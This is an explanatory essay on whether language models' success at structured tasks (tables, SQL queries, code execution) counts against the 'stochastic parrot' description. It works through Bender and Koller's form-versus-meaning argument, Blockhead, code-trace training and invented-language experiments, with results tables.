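# Whether usefulness at structured tasks shows that language models are more than parrots

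## The parrot claim and what counts as a structured task

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and returns probabilities for what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the critical name "stochastic parrot" for them in 2021. They meant that a language model combines words by probability (the "stochastic" part) without reference to what the words mean (the "parrot" part). People have since used language models for work on code, spreadsheets and databases, where a wrong answer is easier to catch than in an essay. Whether success at that work is evidence against the parrot claim depends on what the claim means and what counts as success.

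### How developers train a language model and turn it into an agent

Training starts from text cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with three numbers. As this example shows, a token need not mean anything by itself. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.39 for a probability of 25% and about 0.11 for 90%. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how input becomes output, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over a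 very large body of text. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. The weights can come to encode anything that lowers the penalty, whether a memorised phrase or a general method.

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more probable. For mathematics and code, developers add reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model produces intermediate steps and a result, a program checks whether the number matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results.

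Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that instruction tuning and human feedback change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they do not leave the core of the model unchanged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A model trained this way has learned from signals about which answers are right, as well as about which word follows which.

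On its own, a language model only returns text. An agent is a language model in a loop with software that acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software, which Bolin calls the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message for the user. Each call to the model is still, as Lin notes, next-token prediction.

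### What the 2021 paper said

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote mainly about the risks of building ever larger language models. They listed energy use, biased and undocumented training data, research effort diverted from other approaches, and readers who mistake fluent output for the words of someone accountable. They presented the paper at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing on 10 March 2021, according to UW News. Their examples were BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came before chat assistants and well before agents.

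Bender and colleagues introduce the phrase "stochastic parrot" while explaining why machine text seems coherent. People make sense of language by guessing at a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do so out of habit even when there is no speaker. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate, any picture of the world or any idea of what the reader is thinking. They therefore describe it as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning".

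An earlier passage bears more directly on work with tables. Bender and colleagues denied that language models' record scores on tests of language understanding showed any understanding, because careful changes to the test data could remove the accidental cues on which the scores depended. In one case described in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), the theoretical paper behind the parrot passage, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow an argument. Its score fell to chance when researchers added a version of each example with one part negated, so that the telltale words no longer favored either answer. The 2021 paper thus already contained a reply to the argument that success shows understanding, which is that a system that handles form well enough may "cheat its way through tests" and score as well as one that understands.

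### Three claims under one name

Lin observes that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique, and that people later used it apart from that critique as a general account of what language models are. In that later use it covers at least three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The mildest reading of the parrot claim describes how text is produced: the model computes probabilities, and the system draws tokens from them. This is true of today's chat assistants and agents, but we can predict almost nothing from it about how well they handle tables, because a model can put nearly all the probability on the right total or on a wrong one. It implies only that answers may vary between runs when the settings allow randomness. The word "haphazardly" overstates the role of chance, since a result is hardly haphazard when the model gives the correct total a probability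 of 99%.

Another claim concerns meaning. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding means recovering i from e. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no way to learn the pairing. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to predict one islander's replies from patterns alone and can stand in for him in small talk. When the other islander asks how to fend off a bear with a few sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never been able to connect the word "stick" to the object.

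In 2020 this argument seemed to predict that language models would fail at structured work. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and thought it patently unfair to expect such a model to execute a program. They also had GPT-2 complete the words "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and Bender and Koller suggested that the problem lay beyond any pure language model. Current models do such sums routinely. This counts against the prediction more than against the argument, which Bender and Koller limited to systems trained only on string prediction. They also grant that unit tests, the small checks in code that pair an input with its expected output, could give a suitably equipped learner a partial link to what the code does. Today's models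 have also been trained on checked answers.

So the claim about meaning does not predict how well current systems will do on a table. Salvaggio (2026) accepts this in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the 2021 passage. Access to a timetable may let a model confirm that a train has left, which makes the model more useful. But the state of the train reaches the model as text, like any other prompt, and Salvaggio doubts that the access changes much at the level of meaning. Understood this way, the claim is not weakened by correct answers about trains, however many, or supported by wrong ones.

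Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, use a falsifiable version of the parrot claim. Their strong parrot hypothesis is that surface statistics, chiefly which words occur near which, suffice to explain what a model does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the view behind it. An older kind of program, the n-gram model, counts how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" and calculates its probabilities from those counts. On the deflationary view, a large language model does the same on an enormous scale, or at best adds a stock of shallow rules of thumb. It would therefore approximate the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by looking up each reply in a gigantic table.

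This hypothesis predicts that accuracy on tables depends on how familiar the surface looks. Accuracy should hold up for column names and layouts that are common in the training data and drop when they are replaced with strange ones. It should drop further when an instruction conflicts with usual wording, such as a note that "paid" marks the orders still open in this file. A parrot in the strong sense would still take "paid" to mean settled.

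### What makes a task structured

A structured task has explicitly organised input, such as a table, a database or a program, and a result that people can largely check against rules. Totalling a column and repairing a function until its tests pass are structured tasks, but writing a letter of condolence is not. Rules can't check everything, because most real requests include something that no rule settles, such as whether "last quarter" means the calendar quarter or the company's fiscal quarter.

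Structured tasks matter to the dispute because their results depend less on the reader's interpretation. Bender and colleagues hold that coherence is in the eye of the beholder, which is a serious objection when the output is an essay or a chat. But a charitable reading cannot turn a total of 75 into 60. However, developers can also train models on whatever a program can check, so we should expect the best results on structured tasks, whatever goes on inside the model. Keller and Eisenmann say that benchmarks show a step change on text problems that a machine can verify, but that the implications for the underlying cognition remain highly disputed.

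Part of the dispute also comes from conflating four terms. A system has *usefulness* for someone's purposes if it saves that person more effort than it takes to use and check. *Competence* is the capacity to get a kind of task right across its range, including new cases. *Reliability* is how consistently the system gets the right result, on repeated tries and under ordinary variation. The meaning of *understanding* is contested. Bender and Koller tie it to recovering what a speaker intends, while Beckmann and Queloz tie it to grasping how the parts of a subject connect, which makes it possible to handle new circumstances. A model could meet one definition and not the other, so a verdict on "understanding" is of little use until its author says which definition applies.

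Competence, reliability, usefulness and understanding do not always occur together. A database program adds up orders almost perfectly, but nobody credits it with understanding. A draft report with two errors is useful to an accountant who spots both in a minute, but a liability to one who spots neither. Competence without reliability is also common, and the problem grows with the length of the job. If a model gets each step right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-step job right only about 35% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that agents were still prone to basic errors that limit their usefulness in many contexts. It also warned that pre-release test scores often seem to overstate practical utility, because the tests do not capture the full complexity of real work. A high score is therefore evidence of competence on the tested range,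 and weaker evidence of reliability, usefulness or understanding.

### Five orders and three routes to one answer

Suppose a small shop keeps this list of orders:

| Customer | Amount | Paid | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | yes | no |
| Ana | 25 | no | no |
| Ben | 60 | no | no |
| Ben | 15 | no | yes |
| Cy | 30 | yes | no |

The owner asks a language model how much each customer owes. The correct answer is that Ana owes 25, Ben owes 60, and Cy owes nothing. The request doesn't say that a cancelled order creates no debt, so the system has to supply that step. A system that counts cancelled orders reports 75 for Ben.

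The model might get the answer by recall. Database tutorials are full of little tables of customers and orders, and if the training data held one very like this, with its solution, the model could return the solution as the likeliest continuation. Or it might apply the rule: leave out the paid rows and the cancelled rows, group the rest by customer, add up. It could write these steps out or go through something equivalent internally. As part of an agent, it might instead write code that applies the rule and let the harness run it:

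```sql
SELECT customer, SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE paid = 'no' AND cancelled = 'no'
GROUP BY customer;
```

Here the database selects the records and adds the amounts. The model turns "owes" into the condition in the WHERE line, which is arguably the only part of the task that involves meaning. Even that could be recall, because textbooks on the subject contain similar queries.

Each route ends in the same two numbers, so the owner cannot tell from them which route the model took. Zimmerman and colleagues make the general point that plausible output does not reveal the process that produced it. Knowing how the model was trained does not settle the question either, because Beckmann and Queloz argue that the goal of predicting the next token leaves open how a model meets it.

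No customer in the table has two open orders, so a program that took each customer's largest open order, without adding anything, would also return Ana 25 and Ben 60. Telling these methods apart requires evidence from outside the answer itself. If Ana had another open order, for 10, the correct rule would return 35 and the shortcut would still return 25. New names and amounts would similarly expose simple recall, and the harness's record of tool calls would show whether any code ran.

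Researchers disagree about whether a large number of right answers counts against the parrot claim. One view is that usefulness is irrelevant, because the phrase concerns what the text is grounded in, not how useful it is. Salvaggio's timetable remark expresses this view, and Bender's own 2026 clarifications bear on it. Zimmerman and colleagues, who tested models on invented languages, hold that competence refutes the strong form of the claim when following familiar surface patterns would lead to a wrong answer. Beckmann and Queloz think it depends on the mechanism behind each success, since the same model contains both crude and sophisticated processes.

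## The view that usefulness does not touch the parrot description

In late 2025 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the parrot idea had led critics to treat open questions about language models as settled. Kagan-Kans thought that calling the models autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were closer to toys than tools, but no longer. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, replied in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that expert criticism never depended on the models being useless, so their usefulness does not answer it. Two of the people who coined the parrot description also defend it, on somewhat different grounds.

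### What the phrase describes

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender argues that "stochastic parrot" describes what a language model is. She never meant the phrase as an empirical hypothesis, so a high test score cannot refute it. A player piano that performs a sonata without a mistake is still a player piano, and calling it one does not predict that it will play wrong notes.

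One common objection is that language models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data. Bender answers that the word "stochastic" already allows for new combinations. A system that draws each token by probability will soon produce a sequence that nobody has written. Another objection is that chatbots now do arithmetic correctly. Bender replies that a chatbot is a product, which may send the sum to a calculator, in which case a right answer is little evidence of what the language model itself can do. Researchers can test how often this happens by taking the tools away.

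Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors in 2021, puts more emphasis on the difference between model and product in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, a post of March 2026. Despite its title, the post is not a retraction. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay critical of the phrase, Mitchell distinguishes whole AI systems, which she does not count as stochastic parrots, from the language models inside them. She also defends the phrase as a guard against concluding that whatever produces fluent language must be intelligent, which people do because they associate such language with intelligence. In the discussion below the essay, a reader quotes one of the 2021 authors as saying that a language model parrots by repeating small spans of text, according to how probable they are as a continuation of what came before, and that developers do not design it to play back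 whole texts.

In the shop example, an agent writes a query for the list of orders, a database runs it, and the owner learns that Ana owes 25 and Ben owes 60. Under Mitchell's distinction, the system got the debts right and the model inside it contributed a probable-looking query, so the parrot description still fits the model. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but it makes it harder to call today's products parrots, because people mostly use the whole system.

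Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" lumps together programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate or generate text, and so creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. She writes that these are separate systems and "they are all purpose-built". Her point is sound for a chess program or a protein predictor but weaker for a language model, because the same weights can produce a translation, a database query and an explanation of either. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, advise people to describe systems by what people build them for or use them to do, and to avoid grand metaphors about cognition. One can describe a very useful system this way without crediting it with any understanding.

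### Critics who grant the usefulness

Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, is more explicit than Bender or Mitchell about what the products now do. Salvaggio accepts that they handle complex tasks efficiently, and that they can write code and keep rewriting it until it works. In Salvaggio's opinion, critics who add "and it doesn't even work" weaken their own case, because a system that did not work would not threaten anyone's job. But Salvaggio still describes an agent as a "stochastic flock", meaning several parrots whose outputs feed into one another. The people who once read intention into text may now read it into code as well, and the code is harder to audit than a single answer.

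Two of Salvaggio's examples concern structured work. In one, a household finance calculator uses a fixed number where it needed a variable. It works for the single man who had it made, but a single mother who relies on it runs up overdraft fees. In the other, a rural town generates a program to schedule rubbish collection and later finds that it has been sending requests to an Excel file that it deletes every night. Both programs seemed useful to the people who ordered them, so the examples show why one satisfied user is weak evidence that a program is right. They give less support to calling the model a "parrot", because human programmers also hard-code numbers that ought to vary, and testing the calculator on a second household would catch the mistake whoever made it.

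Bender objected to the essay's opening claim that the technology is advancing. She asked how Salvaggio was measuring the advance, and what the models could do that the 2021 authors had said they could not. Salvaggio answered that the advance was in the experience of using the models, which sometimes produce the text, code or images people ask for. Salvaggio was by then moving away from the flock metaphor, partly because Mitchell's post had raised doubts about applying a term for models to agents. So even the phrase's defenders disagree about how widely it applies.

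Another version of the view holds that what matters is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Ray and Guest (2026), who argue this in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, fault both the critics who use the parrot metaphor to counter hype and those who soften their criticism as the models improve. They want to use the parrot phrase more precisely, to specify what people give up when they delegate mental work and who bears the loss. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, distinguishes devices that displace human mental labour (harmful), enhance it (beneficial) or replace it (neutral). One of her comparisons is between the abacus and mental arithmetic.

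Suppose the shop's bookkeeper hands the monthly totals to an agent. If she now has time to chase the debts, the agent may have enhanced her work. If after a year nobody in the shop can tell when a total is wrong, the shop has lost something, even if every total so far was correct. Accuracy scores can't show which of these has happened, so usefulness is irrelevant to that question, or at least only a small part of the answer. But Ray and Guest also describe what the models do as statistical pattern-matching that substitutes for thinking, which is a claim about how the models work and needs its own evidence.

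### The argument from form, step by step

The parrot description draws on an argument that Bender and Koller made in 2020. A precursor to that argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. In it, a person who speaks no Chinese sits in a room with Chinese books and a set of rules. The person receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce good answers in Chinese. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that there is no understanding anywhere inside it. If he is right, correct answers alone never prove understanding, however many there are.

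A well-known reply to Searle is that the person is only a part of the room, and that the room as a whole understands. Mitchell's distinction between models and systems is similar, but she need not accept this reply. She can deny that a whole system is a stochastic parrot without claiming that it understands.

Searle imagined somebody who already had the rules. Bender and Koller asked how a system could learn such rules when its training data contain nothing but text, and they drew on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that nobody could learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary alone. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

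1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A pure language model, trained only to predict strings, receives expressions and nothing else.
3. The expressions alone do not contain enough information to determine what they relate to.
4. So the model cannot learn the relation, however much text it receives.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, it will respond wrongly where a speaker who knows the meaning would respond rightly.

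The shop's table of orders shows why someone might accept the third step. If the table were in an unknown script, a patient reader could discover that certain marks occur only in the last column and that one mark is far more common than another. But the same rows could record loans, bets or parcels, and no amount of counting would show which. Natural text is much richer than five rows, and many people think this richness makes it possible to learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller reply that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because more text only adds more form.

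Bender and Koller's definition of meaning includes conventional meaning, which matters for office work. An expression's conventional meaning stays constant across its uses, and a listener combines it with knowledge of the situation to work out what the speaker intends. When a business owner asks "How much does each customer owe?", any English speaker knows the conventional meaning, but the owner's wish to leave out cancelled orders is part of the intention. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained purely on form learns neither conventional meaning nor intention.

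The octopus on the telegraph cable illustrates the last two steps. When one islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that "Cool idea, great job!" tends to follow similarly worded messages. The islander may well accept the reply, since she supplies the meaning herself. The octopus is exposed only when she asks for help against a bear. Bender and Koller put the same emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model. One completion included advice to punch the bear with a stick and then run "faster to the store".

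By this standard, a real parrot does better than the language models called parrots. Mawhorter (2026) points out in *What Kinds of Conversations Can You Have With a Parrot?* that a bird that answers "Polly want a cracker?" knows what "cracker" refers to, and refers to the same thing as the person asking. Despite its small vocabulary, the bird has a firm link to crackers that the octopus lacks, even with the whole vocabulary.

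Bender and Koller depart from Searle in the fifth step. Searle assumed that a system could manipulate symbols well enough to pass for one that understands. Bender and Koller said that a system trained only on form could not, and would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They reasoned that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. Usefulness therefore bears on the 2020 argument, because success can refute a prediction of failure. But it does not bear on the definition of meaning in the first step, which Bender's 2026 position mainly depends on.

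The argument about infinite memorisation is also less convincing for arithmetic than for conversation. There are infinitely many sums, but nobody needs to memorise them, because the finite procedure for adding in columns covers them all. If training on text can produce such a procedure, a model can answer sums that were not in its training data, whether or not we say that it knows what a number is.

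### Sums and programs since 2020

In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as an external world that language has to connect with, and they took GPT-2's wrong sums as a sign that the connection was missing. Models can now do much harder mathematics, and *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* places them at the level of human experts or geniuses in both contest and research mathematics.

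One can defend the 2020 claim by correctly pointing out that today's models, after their later training, are no longer pure language models. But Bender and Koller wrote that their argument does not apply to a system trained further on data that mark relations between pieces of text, such as reading-comprehension questions with answers, and that such a system might learn some aspects of meaning. On this defense, their argument cannot establish that current assistants learn no meaning, because it covers only pure language models, which few people now use directly.

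Programs make a sharper test because Bender and Koller specified what a program's meaning is. They defined the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and held that a system that has learned the meaning of a programming language knows how to execute code in it. Their imagined model was trained on code alone, with no pairs of inputs and outputs to learn from.

Developers have since supplied the missing pairs. Consider this short program in Python:

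```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y

z = f(3)
```

When a computer runs the program, x becomes 3, then y becomes 4, then z becomes 4. An execution trace is a record of the lines executed and the values after each one. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes how a model is trained on traces. The model is given the program and part of the trace, and it has to predict the next line to run and the resulting values. Doing this over many programs trains it to simulate the computer that runs them.

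*CWM* (2025) reports on Code World Model, which was trained in this way. The researchers tested it on CruxEval, where the task is to state what a short function returns for a given input. The model got 94% right when it first reasoned in ordinary language, and 88% when it wrote out a full trace line by line. Reasoning in ordinary language took an average of 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for the trace. When the model had to predict the result in a single step, its trace training gave it no advantage over the usual method of showing it a few solved examples.

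The calculator reply does not explain these scores, because the model predicted the outputs itself, without a computer running the functions. Other papers besides *CWM* describe similar work. The models in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) predict a program's state after a programmer's command, such as a command to step into a function or run to a chosen line. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training data made by a language model that turns traces into prose explanations. That model is instructed to follow the trace strictly, since bugs may stop the code from doing what the names suggest. If a function called `add_one` actually subtracts one, the explanation must describe subtraction, so this kind of training discourages a model from relying on familiar words.

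The ability has limits. CruxEval functions are short. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), which concerns longer real-world programs, cites earlier evaluations in which models were fragile on code that repeats steps many times. A model that is right on 94% of short functions has therefore learned much, but not all, of what Python programs do.

These results fit one half of the 2020 paper very well. Bender and Koller attributed the problem to what was missing from the training data, and once developers supplied it, models learned to predict what code does. But the results also make it harder to defend extending the parrot description to these models. By the paper's own criterion, a system that can work out what a program returns has learned some of that program's meaning, and a defender who denies this has to change the criterion.

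### Whether a query result is more than text

A defender might answer that the outputs are only more text. The 4 in a trace is a character on a screen, just like the letters of the program. Salvaggio makes this argument about train timetables.

That position is reasonable for trains, but it does not carry over to programs. A train is a physical thing, and the timetable only reports on it. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program as a function from inputs to outputs, and a written output is an actual value of that function. They also allow the world outside language to be abstract, and mention bank accounts and computer file systems as examples that people can talk about.

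It matters whether something other than wording determines which output is paired with which input. Someone writing about a program can claim that it produced any output, but a trace records what the computer produced, and different wording would not have changed that. A database likewise determines the result of a query on a table. If the training data contain thousands of tables, each with a query and the rows the database returned, the data carry information about what the query language does, beyond which words usually appear together in queries.

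Bender has conceded that models trained on images together with text have a "thin" understanding, and the reasoning seems to extend to code. In another thought experiment from 2020, a model receives large amounts of English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It can't, because it has never seen a sentence paired with a picture. Captions would provide that pairing, as query results do for a database language. If anything, the case for code is stronger, because a program's output is what the program computes, while a photograph only depicts a dog.

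So if a model trained on captioned photographs has a thin understanding of "dog", it is hard to deny that a model trained on queries and results has a thin understanding of `SUM`. The understanding is still thin because any set of examples is finite, and a model may learn a rule that fits all of them but fails elsewhere, as the rule "take the largest open order" fit the shop's five rows.

The words in the owner's request also differ from the words in the query. `WHERE paid = 'no'` means a certain selection of rows, and a model can learn that meaning completely from query results. "Owes" concerns Ana, her money and an obligation between two people, but the database returns 25 whether or not Ana exists. A model can learn from pairs of queries and results how to compute a debt once somebody has said what counts as one, but it can't learn from them what it is to be in debt, or that this owner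 wants cancelled orders left out.

Instruction tuning and human feedback do give the model some information about intentions. Salvaggio treats this feedback as grounding the model to a person outside it. He admits that the 2021 paper's hardest claim to accept is that there is no model of the reader's state of mind, since a whole industry adjusts the text to suit an imagined reader. Bender can fairly reply that a preference for certain answers is very different from an intention to communicate. On structured tasks, then, the form argument is weaker for the formal part of the work than for the human words around it.

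### What the description can tell a user

If the parrot description predicts nothing, usefulness can't refute it, but nobody can use it to predict what the systems will fail at either. An accountant deciding which spreadsheets to hand over needs to know where errors are likely, and the player piano comparison doesn't help her work that out.

*Hunting undead stochastic parrots* makes a related complaint. It separates at least seven claims that people make with the phrase, and finds some refuted, some still open and some impossible to refute. Because the claims share a label, a critic who loses the argument over one can switch to another without saying so. Bender and Koller's paper shows how a thesis about meaning can survive contrary evidence. They considered programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If such programs became as accurate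 as ordinary translation systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but their argument would then imply that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone can say the same about doing sums, writing code or working with spreadsheets. Zimmerman and colleagues avoid this difficulty by setting the term aside and testing only the strong parrot hypothesis.

Defenders of the phrase can reasonably reply that a description can guide people without forecasting scores. In a talk to agent designers quoted in Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio called the phrase a technical description of "what we could reliably infer" about a model's output, and said it was never an indictment of what the system could do. Similarly, classifying a statement as hearsay changes what a court may conclude from it without implying that the statement is false. For the accountant, the description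 means that a confident explanation printed beside a total is no evidence that the total is right, and that she or the firm that sold her the product must answer for the figure, because the model cannot. This advice remains sensible however useful the product becomes.

The advice to check the output is incomplete, because it applies equally to a system that gets one total in three wrong and to one that gets one in ten thousand wrong. An accountant has to decide whether to recompute every figure or only a sample. To decide, she needs error rates on her kind of spreadsheet, which she can't get from any account of communicative intent.

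The phrase's defenders also sometimes go beyond description. In a Harvey Mudd College lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to asking a Magic 8 ball. Taken literally, this is a prediction, and it is wrong for structured work. A Magic 8 ball's answers have nothing to do with the question, whereas Code World Model's answers varied with the program and the input, and 94% of them matched what the program returns. Bender may have meant only that nothing in a language model aims at the truth, so a correct answer is a by-product of predicting likely text. That was a fair account of GPT-2, but it is harder to defend for models whose developers run the code, compare the result with the right answer, and adjust the weights to make right answers more common.

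## The view that competence on new tasks refutes the parrot claim

A single right answer is weak evidence of how a system works, because many methods could have produced it. People who think competence refutes the parrot claim can accept this, because they argue from right answers on many unfamiliar tasks. They think the only reasonable explanation for these answers is that the model represents the structure of the task. If they are right, surface statistics are not enough to explain what the model does, and the strong parrot hypothesis is false. This would not refute Bender's use of "stochastic parrot" as a description, or the view that understanding requires recovering what a speaker intends.

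### How the argument runs

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it when she diagnoses measles in a child who has a rash, a fever and a classmate with measles. The symptoms don't prove the diagnosis, but measles explains them better than anything else she can think of. Her conclusion is weaker if she has overlooked a plausible alternative.

Suppose someone makes up 20 order lists, each with ten open orders of between 1 and 100 dollars, and a model totals all 20 correctly. The model cannot be remembering the totals, because the lists are new. It is also unlikely to be guessing. A program that always guessed the most common total, 505, would be right about once in 230 lists and would have about a 1 in 10^47 chance of getting all 20 right. Word patterns would not help either, because nothing about the words "customer" and "amount" makes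 512 more likely to come next than 521. The best remaining explanation is that the model has some way of adding the numbers.

Critics can challenge this argument in several ways. If the training data contained the lists or close copies of them, the lists were not new. If the model passed the numbers to a spreadsheet program, the totals mainly show that the program can add. And if familiar wording pointed to the right answer, the test did not rule out that the model relied on surface statistics. Hardly anyone argues that luck explains success on tasks with such specific answers.

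A critic may also accept that the lists were new and that the model did the work, but still doubt the conclusion, since a patchwork of shortcuts could give the same totals. Researchers look for evidence inside the model to settle whether it used such shortcuts. A model that fails on real spreadsheets or easy questions may still have represented the structure of the 20 lists, but its competence is narrower than its success on those lists suggested.

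### What Blockhead can and cannot explain

In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine known as Blockhead to show that behavior alone cannot establish intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way as the current one and gives the next line. It would converse as sensibly as the programmers could, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

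Block's argument required only that such a machine be possible in principle. Nobody could build one, even for small tables. A table with 10 rows and 3 columns has 30 cells, and if each cell can hold any of 100 values, there are 10^60 possible tables. Alibaba's model Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Even if each token had been a whole table with its answer, the training data would have covered fewer than one in 10^46 of the possible tables. Real tables vary less than this, since prices cluster and shops sell the same things repeatedly, but ten plausible values per cell would still allow 10^30 tables. So a model that is usually right about tables drawn at random from such a range is not looking up the answers.

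This calculation rules out a lookup table but not shortcuts, because a shortcut takes up hardly any space. "Take each customer's largest open order" fits on one line and gives an answer for every possible list of orders. If only one test list in twenty includes a customer with two open orders, the shortcut scores 95%, and several shortcuts that cover each other's gaps could score higher. To rule out a shortcut, a tester needs a case where it gives a different answer from the correct rule.

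### Languages that work against English

In October 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues reported an experiment built around such cases. They described invented languages to the models in plain English and asked for stories or translations, without giving sample answers. Correct answers had to go against familiar patterns of letters or words.

They tested four models in five configurations. One was an OpenAI model, which they call GPT-4o in the text but GPT-4 in their table of models. The others were the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3 without instruction tuning, and Qwen3, which they ran with and without the "thinking" mode in which it writes out intermediate steps. They collected 50 separate outputs for each configuration and rule, and varied the wording of the prompts. All of these models were well behind the best ones by the time of the report.

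The story tasks tested whether models just echo the prompt. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story, as a baseline. Another listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and QJ, and mentioned that one could make a language from them, but asked for a story in English. A third gave the same list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just echoed the prompt, both prompts with the list would have produced similar numbers of rare pairs. The pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in the OpenAI model's typical English story and 56.6% in its typical story in the new language.

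In the double-verb tasks, models had to write English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause and mark that verb with the ending "-qw". A second version of the prompt added that the extra verb should feel random and not be closely related to the other one. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where verbs that occur close together are usually related. The researchers scored the similarity of the two verbs in each pair, with 1 for the same meaning and values near 0 for unrelated meanings. Under the first prompt, the median was about 0.9 for most models, which often chose near-synonyms. Under the second, it fell to between 0.17 and 0.34.

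Translation is the strictest of the three tests because it has an answer key. In one task, models had to translate "Mary spoke to her mother. Mary's mother smiled" from one invented language into another. The ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future in the second, so a model that copied the ending would write that Mary will speak to her mother. The second language names relatives by counting generations. John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John", so Mary's mother must be "she-before-Mary", written `px-mqi-Mary`.

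The hardest task used a language of digits and punctuation marks, so that the answer had no characters in common with the prompt. In this language 0 is a space, 8 is "cat", 3 is a pronoun, 7 is "father" and 75 is "mother". Other symbols mark possession, gender, tense and mood. The sentences "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad" become:

```text
354075608095!-3408607095#-
```

The first sentence breaks up at the zeros into `354` (her), `756` (mother's), `8` (cat) and `95!` (was happy).

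The table below gives the median results. The translation scores measure how closely the letters or digits match the answer key, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a perfect match). For Llama and for Qwen without thinking, the story figures come from raw output, with stray commentary and repeated prompts left in.

| Model | Rare pairs: English story, then new language | Verb similarity: first prompt, then second | Translation with letters | Translation with digits |
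|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 2.1%, 62.9% | 0.91, 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI model | 0.2%, 56.6% | 0.91, 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 4.2%, 39.6% | 0.90, 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.6%, 70.7% | 0.90, 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama 3 | 0%, 0.04% | 0.87, 0.34 | 0.39 | 0 |

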